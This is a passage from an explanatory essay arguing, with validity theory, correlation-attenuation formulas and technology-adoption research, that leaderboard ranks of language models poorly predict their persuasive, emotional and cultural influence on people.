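# Why Capability Benchmarks Fail to Predict a Model's Social Influence

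## What benchmarks rank and what social influence consists of

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers and outside testers use capability benchmarks to compare models. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scorable answers, usually in mathematics, coding, science or factual knowledge. Social influence is a change that a model causes in people's beliefs, feelings, behaviour or language, in individuals or across a population. For example, someone may leave a conversation with a different opinion about immigration, in a calmer mood, or with an email in a style they would not have used alone.

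Whether the cleverest model is also the most influential depends a good deal on what benchmarks measure and what influence consists of.

### How a leaderboard produces a rank

A benchmark is a set of tasks with checkable answers, given to every model under the same conditions. A rule turns each output into a number, for example by comparing the answer to a physics problem with the known solution or by running tests on code. The usual score is the share of tasks a model gets right on the first attempt, averaged over repeated runs.

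A leaderboard ranks models by score, and the best-known leaderboards first combine several benchmarks into an index. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, launched the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index covers nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What earns credit | Weight |
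|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | Business documents that meet set criteria and compare well with other models' documents | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | Goals completed in simulated office software, with zero for breaking a guardrail | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | Answers about long documents that satisfy every criterion | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Code changes good enough for a project's maintainer to accept | 15% |
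| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Software and system tasks that pass every test | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | Research workflows that pass every test | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | Correct answers to research-level physics problems | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | Correct facts (10%) and not guessing when ignorant (5%) | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | Correct answers to expert-level questions | 10% |

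The index is a weighted average of a model's benchmark scores. Ten more points on FrontierCode raise the index by 1.5, and ten more on GDP.pdf raise it by 0.5. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head wins, as in chess. The firm converts this rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists its score as 65, against a median of 40 for comparable models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (60), Claude Opus 5.5 (59) and GPT-6.2 Sol (57).

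Such a rank is informative, but it applies only to a particular index and setting. When the fifth version came out, six models led at least one of the nine benchmarks, and the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, led three. Changing the weights can also change the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a rival benchmark. Its 206 tasks cover fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law.

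The effort setting, which governs how much computation most current models spend before answering, matters at least as much. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on maximum effort and 35 on low effort, one point below Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 on maximum effort. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked first, took an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. Those tasks are far longer than a turn of conversation, so the figures do not carry over to chat. Still, a model that an app runs at low effort would rank well down the table.

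None of the nine benchmarks has the model interact with a person. The instructions for AA-Briefcase, the one most like office work, include the sentence "You cannot interact with the user during the task." Software checks some of the results and other language models grade the rest. The firm also runs HealthBench, in which models reply to health conversations, but excludes it from the index. A language model grades these replies too, and the test does not measure their effect on actual patients.

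The pattern extends beyond one firm. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. By its classification, ten of the fifteen most popular tested mathematics, alone or among other subjects. The other five covered coding, factual accuracy and following instructions, and none of the fifteen concerned persuasion or emotional effect.

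Reiter, in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, argues that very few people use models for mathematics or hard science questions, and that the field neglects emotional sensitivity because it is hard to measure. He overstates the first point a little now that scientists use models routinely, though it probably still holds for the general public. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026) notes that even benchmarks for creative work usually score the model acting alone, and that it is unclear whether a higher score means that a person and a model will do better work together.

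### What pre-training and post-training contribute

A model's score and its conversational manner both come out of training, which has two broad stages.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer has the model guess each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens slightly more probable, which lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding text). Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and programming languages, and trains on many examples of people arguing with, consoling and flattering one another. Some benchmarks target this stage. Baack and colleagues point out that MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020, was an attempt to test the knowledge that models pick up in pre-training.

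After pre-training, a model continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations. They also have people or other models compare pairs of responses, and adjust the model towards the kind the raters preferred. Post-training largely determines how long the model's answers are, how readily it agrees, when it refuses, and whether it talks as though it had feelings.

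Post-training affects a model's benchmark rank as well as its manner. Developers also use it to reward correct solutions to mathematical and coding problems, and much of the recent rise in benchmark scores comes from this training. A developer can work on either rank or manner without aiming to change the other, so two models built on the same pre-trained base could score alike and still differ in how warmly or insistently they talk. The only trait of this sort that the Intelligence Index directly rewards is the willingness to admit ignorance, through AA-Omniscience.

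### What counts as social influence

Psychologists defined influence broadly long before chatbots. Russell's *Social impact theory* quotes Bibb Latané's 1981 definition, which includes changes in feelings, motives, beliefs, values and behaviour that result from the real or imagined presence or actions of others. Persuasion is only one part of this. For language models, it helps to distinguish four objects of influence, since a model may affect one without affecting the others.

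Beliefs are the easiest to study, because a survey can ask about them before and after a conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this method with 5,198 people. Some talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Others watched a teacher make the case on video, and a control group watched something unrelated. Everyone then rated three policy statements on five-point scales. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the people a model tried to persuade and the control group.

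A model can change how users feel without changing their opinions. Reiter, who works on AI for patients, reports that models repeatedly write things that upset them, and even an entirely accurate text can do this. Over many conversations, a user may also form an attachment in the non-clinical sense, a bond whose signs include reliance on the model and distress at separation from it.

Behaviour needs to be measured separately from opinion. In 1958 the psychologist Herbert Kelman described compliance, in which people go along with others outwardly while still disagreeing privately. People can also change their minds without acting on it. To estimate how many votes a chatbot could win, Chen and colleagues have to assume that people who change their survey answers will also change their votes.

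A model's effects on language and culture may not be noticeable in any one person. A chatbot might improve a thousand applicants' cover letters but make them all sound the same. This loss of variety in what many people write, say or think is called homogenisation. *Position: Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks* draws on 2 million user prompts and finds that everyday writing, such as emails and social media posts, is among the most common uses of language models and that existing benchmarks cover it badly.

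Influence, as defined here, can be good or bad. A chatbot influences a worker whether it talks him into taking an HIV test or out of it. In other cases, such as the tuition policy, people will disagree about which direction is good.

### An accounting formula

How much influence a model has in total depends on more than how strongly it moves each person. A simple way to keep track is:

**total influence = people reached × exposures per person × effect per exposure × share of the effect that lasts**

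An exposure is one occasion, such as a conversation, when the model could have an effect. Public health researchers have used similar arithmetic for years, in a framework called RE-AIM. *Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction*, which evaluates an emergency garment in Zambian health facilities, defines an impact score as reach multiplied by effectiveness. In that study, 88% of participating facilities used the garment and 97% of uses were clinically appropriate, which gives a score of about 0.85. *Test@work*, which applies the framework to HIV testing on building sites, includes both positive and negative consequences in effectiveness and treats long-term effect as a separate dimension.

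The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of how the last term behaves. The chatbot's effect on the average of the three ratings was 0.363 scale points straight after the conversation and 0.206 five weeks later, so about 57% of it lasted. The video's effect shrank at nearly the same rate. But the share that lasts depends on the measure. On a cruder one, the proportion of people who supported the tuition policy at all, the gain fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so less than 40% of it lasted.

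Reaching people was the hard part. The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to their chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, at most 73 (under 1%) went on to send the chatbot two messages. A campaign like this has to draw strangers into a conversation, whereas a popular assistant already has users, so its reach depends on how many people start using it and continue.

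A model's reach can far outweigh its effect on each person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the top-ranked model has 20 million users and shifts their opinion on some question by 10 points on a 100-point scale, while a lower-ranked model has 400 million users and shifts theirs by 6. Assume that exposures per person and the share of the shift that lasts are the same for both.

| Hypothetical model | Users | Effect | Users × effect |
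|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 20 million | 10 points | 200 million |
| Lower-ranked | 400 million | 6 points | 2,400 million |

The second model has 12 times the total influence, although the first is more persuasive to any given user. To match the second without reaching more people, the first would have to move each user by 120 points, which the scale does not allow.

Of the four terms, a capability score is most likely to inform the effect per exposure, since a model that knows more and reasons better may also argue better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models tried to steer a voter towards a randomly chosen side, and the generally stronger models did better. However, the voter was always another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and people may respond differently. Capability could also bring in users and give them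 reasons to return, although price and habit affect this too. Better arguments might have longer-lasting effects, but capability benchmarks don't measure how long an effect lasts.

The formula is rough. It multiplies averages, which is exact only if the terms are unrelated across people. If the heaviest users are also the easiest to influence, the true total is larger. The hundredth conversation on a subject presumably has less effect than the first, so multiplying the effect from a one-off experiment by a hundred would overstate the total. Opposite effects also cancel out, so a model that moved half its users five points to the left and half five points to the right would score zero even though it influenced all of them.

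The formula leaves out spread from person to person. Someone whom a chatbot convinces may convince a friend, and phrases a model uses often reach people who have never used a chatbot. If each changed person went on to change *r* others by the same amount, with *r* below 1, and so on down the chain, the total would be 1/(1 − *r*) times the formula's result, or double at *r* = 0.5.

### Rank among the models people could choose

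Capability matters because a program that cannot hold a conversation will persuade nobody, and few people would keep using it. But a regulator, or a company deciding what to test before a release, usually compares only the models that people could choose at a given time, given their prices and which apps offer them. Nearly all of those models write fluently and know a great deal.

Suppose two such models are available to the same people in the same month. Does knowing which one ranks higher help predict which will change people more? The answer may differ between a single conversation and the total. In the hypothetical example, rank correctly predicts which model has more influence in a single conversation, but is wrong about the total by a factor of twelve. Even if rank predicted neither, capability could still be necessary for influence. Perhaps ability adds to influence only up to some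 level that every available model has already passed, in which case the remaining differences in rank would be of little use in predicting influence.

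## How validity theory explains the gap

Psychologists have debated for more than a century what people can conclude from a test score. An employer who gives applicants a puzzle uses the results to predict how well they will do the job. Someone who uses a model's benchmark rank to predict its influence on people is making the same kind of inference. Psychologists call such an inference valid to the extent that evidence supports it, and they have developed several ways to collect that evidence.

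### What counts as evidence for a test

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, sorted validity into types according to what the tester cares about. A tester who cares about a later outcome outside the test needs predictive validity, which is how well test scores forecast that outcome. To estimate it, the tester gives the test, measures the outcome later and computes the correlation between the two. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the scores don't help in a straight-line prediction of the outcome.

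A test can predict an outcome it does not resemble. A block test may identify good workers even if the employer has no use for skill with blocks. So the fact that capability benchmarks don't involve people does not show that they cannot predict influence. A physics score could predict persuasion quite well, but researchers would have to test whether it does.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran a check of this kind, but with other tests as the outcomes. They tested 23 models from six families on four well-known common-sense benchmarks, including Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions. The same models then did eight further tasks, such as spotting sarcasm, interpreting indirect requests and keeping track of what a character wrongly believes. After controlling for model size and scores on unrelated tests, they found that the common-sense scores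 clearly and consistently improved predictions for only two of the eight: the task on false beliefs and one on whether physical events are plausible. The scores did little to predict how well a model recognised sarcasm or a speaker's feelings. Social benchmarks did not predict social tasks especially well either. Some of the task sets were tiny (the one on feelings had 31 items), so the failures may partly be noise. Even so, the benchmarks were inconsistent predictors of other multiple-choice tests, which resemble them far more than effects on actual people do.

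A test has content validity when its tasks are a fair sample of the domain the tester wants to know about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would be a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers. A test with content validity for social influence would have to sample the occasions on which models affect people, such as when a voter asks about a policy or a teenager looks for comfort, but capability benchmarks leave these out.

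Some qualities, such as anxiety and reasoning, have neither an agreed outcome to check a test against nor an agreed list of tasks. For these, Cronbach and Meehl turn to construct validity, which is how far a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. In their invented example, a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the makers only want to predict sweating, but if they say the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to deal with rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. They might show that high scorers strike their friends as tense and that scores are almost unrelated to career aims.

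A developer who says that a benchmark measures mathematical reasoning also has to justify that claim. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. The likely reason is that the original questions were in the models' training data, in which case the original scores partly reflect memory.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a check that needs only the correlations between tests. Two tests of the same quality should agree even if they use different methods (convergent validity). They should also agree with each other more than with tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). The discriminant check catches tests that measure a familiar quality under a new name.

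Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test concerns social skill. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike studied the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which covered skills such as remembering faces and recognising mental states. In the part of his data that Campbell and Fiske reprint, three social subtests correlate with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31, and with subtests of general mental alertness at between 0.29 and 0.48. These figures therefore give no evidence that the test measured anything social apart from general ability. The result could mean that social skill is simply general ability. It could also reflect the test's format, since every subtest was an exam-style exercise, and such exercises may favour people who are good at exams whatever the subject.

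Language-model benchmarks have a similar problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks whose scores were too close together or too sensitive to formatting, then compared how the rest ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with each other, so the rankings give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they shared a label such as "bias", though Desai and colleagues caution that "bias" may cover several things that have no reason to go together.

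One bias benchmark, BBQ, looks more like Thorndike's case. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to know. A model may say John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks.

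Grading methods also affected how benchmarks ranked models. Some benchmarks ask for free-text responses and have another language model, called a judge model, grade them against written criteria. These benchmarks tended to rank models similarly, whatever their subject. Desai and colleagues found that shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A new benchmark of empathy, for example, could agree with an older one mainly because a judge model grades both.

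Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two ways a score can go wrong. A test can leave out part of the quality it is meant to measure, or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to that quality. A leaderboard rank would have both problems as a measure of influence. It leaves out a model's tone, readiness to agree and number of users, and it rises with skills such as repairing software, which hardly matter in most conversations.

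### How benchmark designers defend their tests

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers do any of this checking. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each, covering the benchmark's purpose, tasks, scoring and the conclusions its designers drew. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

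Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contentious. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty to compare models. Rankings need such estimates because a model that gets 80% of 500 questions right has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, often more than the gap between it and the model with the closest score.

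Other figures are more relevant to influence. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. While 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program checks the model's answer against a stored one, only 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching is inexpensive and repeatable, but the designer must know the answer in advance, which is possible for a sum but not for whether a reply will calm someone down.

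The review ends with eight recommendations. Designers should precisely define the quality they want to measure and score its components separately, keep unrelated skills such as following a strict output format from affecting the result, and choose tasks that represent the whole domain. If they reuse old material, they should say so and examine its weaknesses. They should also check whether the questions have leaked into training data, report uncertainty, study models' errors, and explain why the tasks and scoring support their claims. Few of these recommendations would be controversial in educational testing. The review covers conference papers, so it may miss benchmarks that companies build and publish themselves, where practice could be better or worse.

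### How Kearns puts numbers on construct validity

Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by reading about them. Kearns (2025), a co-author of that review, analyzed scores in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the results of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice tasks that includes logic puzzles, counting and sarcasm detection.

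Kearns first examined the correlations between tasks, which were all positive, ranging from 0.11 to 0.93 with an average of 0.64. This supports convergent validity but counts against discriminant validity, because if a model that is good at one task is good at nearly all of them, the scores are not evidence that the tasks measure different things.

The obvious suspect was size. Models with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) do better at most things. So Kearns fitted a curve to each task that predicts a model's score from its size:

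**score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp[−α(log *n* − β)])**

Here *n* is the number of parameters and *c* is the score that random guessing would earn. The curve is S-shaped. A larger β means a model has to be bigger before its score starts to rise, and a larger α means the score then rises faster. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores from the real ones and correlated the differences across tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained only some of the agreement between tasks.

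The next step was factor analysis, a method that psychologists use to look for a few hidden abilities behind many scores. It treats a model's scores as

***x* = *Lf* + *e***

where *x* lists the scores, *f* lists the model's hidden abilities, *L* holds the weight of each ability in each task, and *e* is error peculiar to each task. Applied to the raw scores, the method produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. It would be tempting to call this general intelligence, and earlier researchers had given a similar factor a name of that sort. But the factor also rose with model size, which accounted for 47% of its variation, and Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size.

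Kearns therefore included size in the statistical model, so that each ability depends partly on log *n* and partly on something else. He also transformed the scores to turn the S-curves into straight lines. Three main factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first is associated with simple counting and parsing, the second with sarcasm, wordplay and judgements about causes, and the third with keeping track of things over many steps. These are at least easier to interpret than one large factor.

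The dominant factor seems to have broken up mainly because the scores were transformed, though Kearns gives much of the credit to the inclusion of size. A version with the transformed scores but without size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding size did improve two standard measures that reward fit and penalise complexity.

Finally, Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other eighteen, and used those estimates to predict how the top fifth of models would do on the hidden task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the best existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The new method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its advantage over the existing one could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64).

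*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adapted the approach to current commercial models, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Developers mostly keep these models' sizes secret, so Zhu used release date instead. Among the 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range included no drop.

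Zhu also held out a benchmark of professional or agentic work and found that a model's average on the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in its score on that one. Benchmark scores therefore predict one another very well. Neither Zhu nor Kearns tested them against anything outside the leaderboards, so their results don't show whether the general factor has much to do with what happens to users.

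Newer models score higher on benchmarks, and they also talk differently from older ones because developers keep changing their post-training. If newer models turned out to be more persuasive, the correlation with benchmark rank could look the same whether the cause was better reasoning or a different way of talking.

### Why a real link can look weak

Suppose researchers measure how far each of several models shifts people's opinions and find that the results correlate only weakly with benchmark scores. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction. The test may not measure what its makers say it does, the theory connecting it to the outcome may be wrong, or the study may have been unable to detect the connection. Two standard formulas show how much the study itself can weaken the correlation.

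One deals with measurement error. Any measurement is a true value plus some random error, and its reliability is the share of variation that comes from true differences. Error widens the spread of both sets of measurements without making them move together, so it shrinks the correlation *r*:

**observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)**

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the benchmark and 0.6 for the outcome, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.44.

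Ranking models whose effects differ only slightly takes a great many people, so even a fairly large experiment could easily have a reliability of only 0.6. In an invented example, the true effects of different models on a 100-point opinion scale have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 1 point. People's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and each model talks to 1,000 people. Chance differences between the groups then add an error of 25/√1,000, or about 0.8 points, to each model's measured effect. The reliability is therefore 1²/(1² + 0.8²), or about 0.6.

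The other formula is for a study that covers only part of the range of scores. Let *u* be the spread of benchmark scores among the models in the study, divided by the spread among all models. Assume that influence rises with the score along a straight line, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. Narrowing the range changes neither the line nor the scatter. But the scores now differ less, so they account for less of the variation in influence. Their contribution to the variance falls from *r*² to *r*²*u*², while the scatter still contributes 1 − *r*². The correlation within the narrower group is the square root of the scores' new share:

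**r′ = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))**

With *r* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.3, this gives 0.22.

Leading models are a narrow group of this kind. Five of the top models on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 scored between 57 and 65, with a standard deviation of roughly 3 points. If the standard deviation across every model on the board were 10 points, *u* would be 0.3. Scores on a single benchmark can be even closer together. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models. Zhu also sensibly advises buyers to compare models from the same release window, but this narrows the range by removing the large differences between generations.

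The two problems add up. The table starts from a true correlation of 0.6 and uses the same reliabilities as before.

| Spread of scores relative to all models (*u*) | Correlation without measurement error | Correlation with measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

If scores and influence both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.6 means that the higher-scoring of two models is also the more influential one about 70% of the time. At a correlation of 0.22, this falls to 57%, only slightly better than chance.

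Measurement error and a narrow range call for different responses, though. Error in the outcome hides a real link, which a bigger experiment would reveal. A narrow range actually weakens the link among the models being compared. A scientist who wants to know whether capability contributes to influence should correct for the range, but a regulator deciding which of this month's leading models to examine first should not. The regulator is choosing only among those models, and the correlation that applies to them is 0.22.

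The formulas do not show that capability and influence are strongly linked. The figure of 0.6 is an assumption, and the correlation among leading models would also be weak if capability mattered little anywhere in the range. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.22 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.75, so a single small comparison can hardly settle the matter. The formulas also assume a linear relationship between capability and influence. If influence levels off above some level of capability, the correlation among leading models could be close to zero.

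### Whether the test or the inference is at fault

People who build benchmarks can reasonably object that nobody wrote physics problems to predict how a chatbot will affect a lonely user, so it seems unfair to fault the problems for failing to do it.

Under validity theory, the fault lies mostly in how people interpret benchmark scores rather than in the benchmarks themselves. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," Cronbach and Meehl wrote, and Messick likewise treated validity as a property of what people take scores to mean. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths, though they have reservations about leaked questions. It would still be valid for that purpose if the highest-scoring models had no effect on anyone's opinions. The mistake would be using the score to predict influence.

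The defence does not cover every benchmark. BBQ is meant to measure a social quality, and Desai and colleagues report that its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. If that score mostly reflects reasoning, the test itself has a problem. Designers also have some influence over how others interpret their results. Cronbach and Meehl expected a test's publisher to state its proposed interpretation and how good the evidence for it was. Messick went further and counted the social consequences of using a score as part of its validity. By that standard, a company that presents an average of nine benchmarks as a measure of "intelligence" bears some responsibility for what readers infer, though less than if it had mentioned influence.

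Some uses of benchmarks come close to the faulty inference. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kearns quotes, classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and it lists benchmarks as one tool for judging this. That is a defensible way to decide which models deserve a closer look, since a rule has to start from something officials can measure. Ignoring a popular companion app because its model ranks fortieth on benchmarks would be much harder to defend.

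There is some evidence that people over-read scores in other fields. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results were often not reliably useful in practice. These cases cannot show how common such failures are, and usefulness is a different outcome from influence, but they involve the same error of treating a good test score as a substitute for an outcome that nobody had measured.

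Cronbach and Meehl also asked for separate evidence for each type of inference people draw from a test. A benchmark rank might predict how far a model shifts opinions about taxes but not whether users grow attached to it or start to write like it. The finding that stronger models were better at steering a simulated voter supports, at most, the inference about opinions, which still needs to be confirmed by measuring effects on people.

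## Why people adopt one model rather than another

In the accounting formula, how many people a model reaches and how often they talk to it both depend on adoption, meaning whether people start using the model and keep using it. If people picked models by benchmark rank, rank would predict total influence fairly well even if it were unrelated to how persuasive or likeable a model is. Researchers have studied how people choose by surveying them about why they intend to use a chatbot and by examining market records of what they pay for or download.

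### Usefulness as the user perceives it

Most of the surveys build on the technology acceptance model, a psychological theory that information systems researcher Fred Davis began in his 1986 doctoral thesis and published in its best-known form in 1989. Davis wanted to predict whether people would accept a new computer system, and he explained their intention to use it by two beliefs. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (Pitts and Motamedi, 2026) defines perceived usefulness as the degree to which someone believes a system will improve their performance, and perceived ease of use as the degree to which they believe it will take no effort. In the model, a system that seems easier to use also seems more useful. In the full version, both beliefs shape a person's attitude to the system, which shapes their intention to use it, which leads to use.

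In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged this theory with several rivals into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, or UTAUT. It keeps usefulness and ease of use under new names and also includes social pressure and access to support, such as training or a help desk. Their 2012 consumer version, UTAUT2, adds enjoyment, price and habit. Habit could matter a good deal for chatbots, since someone who opens the same app every morning may never compare it with another.

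Researchers in this field use "social influence" to mean pressure from other people, such as a friend, teacher or boss who expects someone to use a chatbot. This is separate from any effect the chatbot then has on that person's beliefs or feelings.

The sociologist Everett Rogers, in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), asked how a new product or practice spreads through a whole population. A few adventurous people try it first, others follow once they hear about it from people they know, and the sceptical come last, so the total number of adopters traces an S-shaped curve. Rogers thought an innovation spreads faster if it beats what people already have, fits their habits, is simple, is easy to try and has results that others can see. In the simplest mathematical version, the number of adopters *N* grows at the rate

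**d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)**

where *K* is the number of people who will eventually adopt and *r* is how quickly adopters win over others. Growth is fastest when half of the eventual adopters have joined.

A chatbot with a head start could stay ahead of a slightly better rival for years. Suppose it has ten times as many users, but the rival spreads at *r* = 0.22 a month instead of 0.20. If both kept growing exponentially, the rival would need ln(10)/0.02, or about 115 months, to catch up, and the market would fill up long before then. The numbers are invented, and the formula ignores people who switch or use both.

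None of these theories includes measured capability as a variable. A benchmark score can affect adoption only by changing how useful people think a model is. The score has to reflect something they do with the model, and they have to notice the difference or hear about it. Someone who wants help with emails may see no difference between two models that are ten points apart on a physics benchmark. News coverage of a leaderboard could also make the top model seem more useful to people who have never tested it. Pitts and Motamedi cite earlier research in which an AI system's measured performance mainly affected people's experience of it, while their expectations beforehand predicted whether they accepted it afterwards.

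### What surveys of chatbot users find

Santini, Bui and colleagues (2026) published the largest synthesis on a single chatbot, *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption*. From 293 articles, they kept 30 with usable statistics, covering 14,037 respondents in 16 countries. They pooled the correlations and fitted an extended version of Davis's theory that includes enjoyment, social pressure and credibility, meaning how accurate and trustworthy respondents find ChatGPT's answers.

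Each path coefficient in the table is the average rise in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the factor on the left rises by one standard deviation and the outcome's other predictors stay the same.

| Factor | Effect on usefulness | Effect on ease of use | Effect on attitude | Effect on intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.286 | 0.266 | – | – |
| Enjoyment | 0.264 | 0.237 | – | – |
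| Social pressure | 0.226 | 0.266 | – | – |
| Ease of use | 0.106 | – | 0.393 | – |
| Usefulness | – | – | 0.345 | 0.360 |
| Attitude | – | – | – | 0.431 |

A factor's total effect on intention is found by multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding up the results. Usefulness has a direct effect of 0.360 and an effect through attitude that Santini and colleagues put at 0.141, for a total of about 0.50. The totals are about 0.20 for credibility, 0.19 for enjoyment and 0.17 for social pressure. Credibility is the closest of these to capability, but its total effect is barely larger than that of enjoyment or social pressure. Taken alone, credibility had the highest correlation with intention (0.60), but its margin of error (0.47 to 0.70) overlapped with those of all the other factors.

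The results of the 30 studies varied widely, and over 90% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Other research leaves open whether usefulness affects intention directly. Pitts and Motamedi surveyed 229 students and found that usefulness was the strongest direct predictor of intention, followed by enjoyment, while ease of use, trust and social pressure had no significant direct link to it. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies and found that usefulness worked indirectly, through trust and attitudes.

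These numbers warrant caution because the outcome is nearly always what people say they intend to do, the respondents are often students, and most of the ChatGPT studies date from soon after its release, when novelty may have mattered more. Pitts and Motamedi accounted for 70.2% of the variation in intention, but the same students rated both the chatbot's usefulness and their own intentions in one questionnaire, and people who like a product tend to give it high marks throughout. Intention also does not always lead to use. In a Dutch study that Pitts and Motamedi cite, the link between the two depended on the university's policy on AI.

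A bigger problem is that Santini and colleagues compare people who were all rating ChatGPT. The coefficients show that people who find ChatGPT more useful are keener to use it, which does not explain why anyone prefers it to Claude or Gemini. Even if the coefficients also held between chatbots, and benchmark scores correlated at 0.3 with how useful people find each one, a model one standard deviation higher on the benchmark would gain only 0.3 × 0.50, or 0.15, standard deviations of intention to use it. Price, habit or a friend's recommendation could easily outweigh that small advantage.

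### What happens when a better model comes out

Market records avoid the problem of self-report. The most detailed public records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection and switch between them easily. It publishes how many tokens each model processes.

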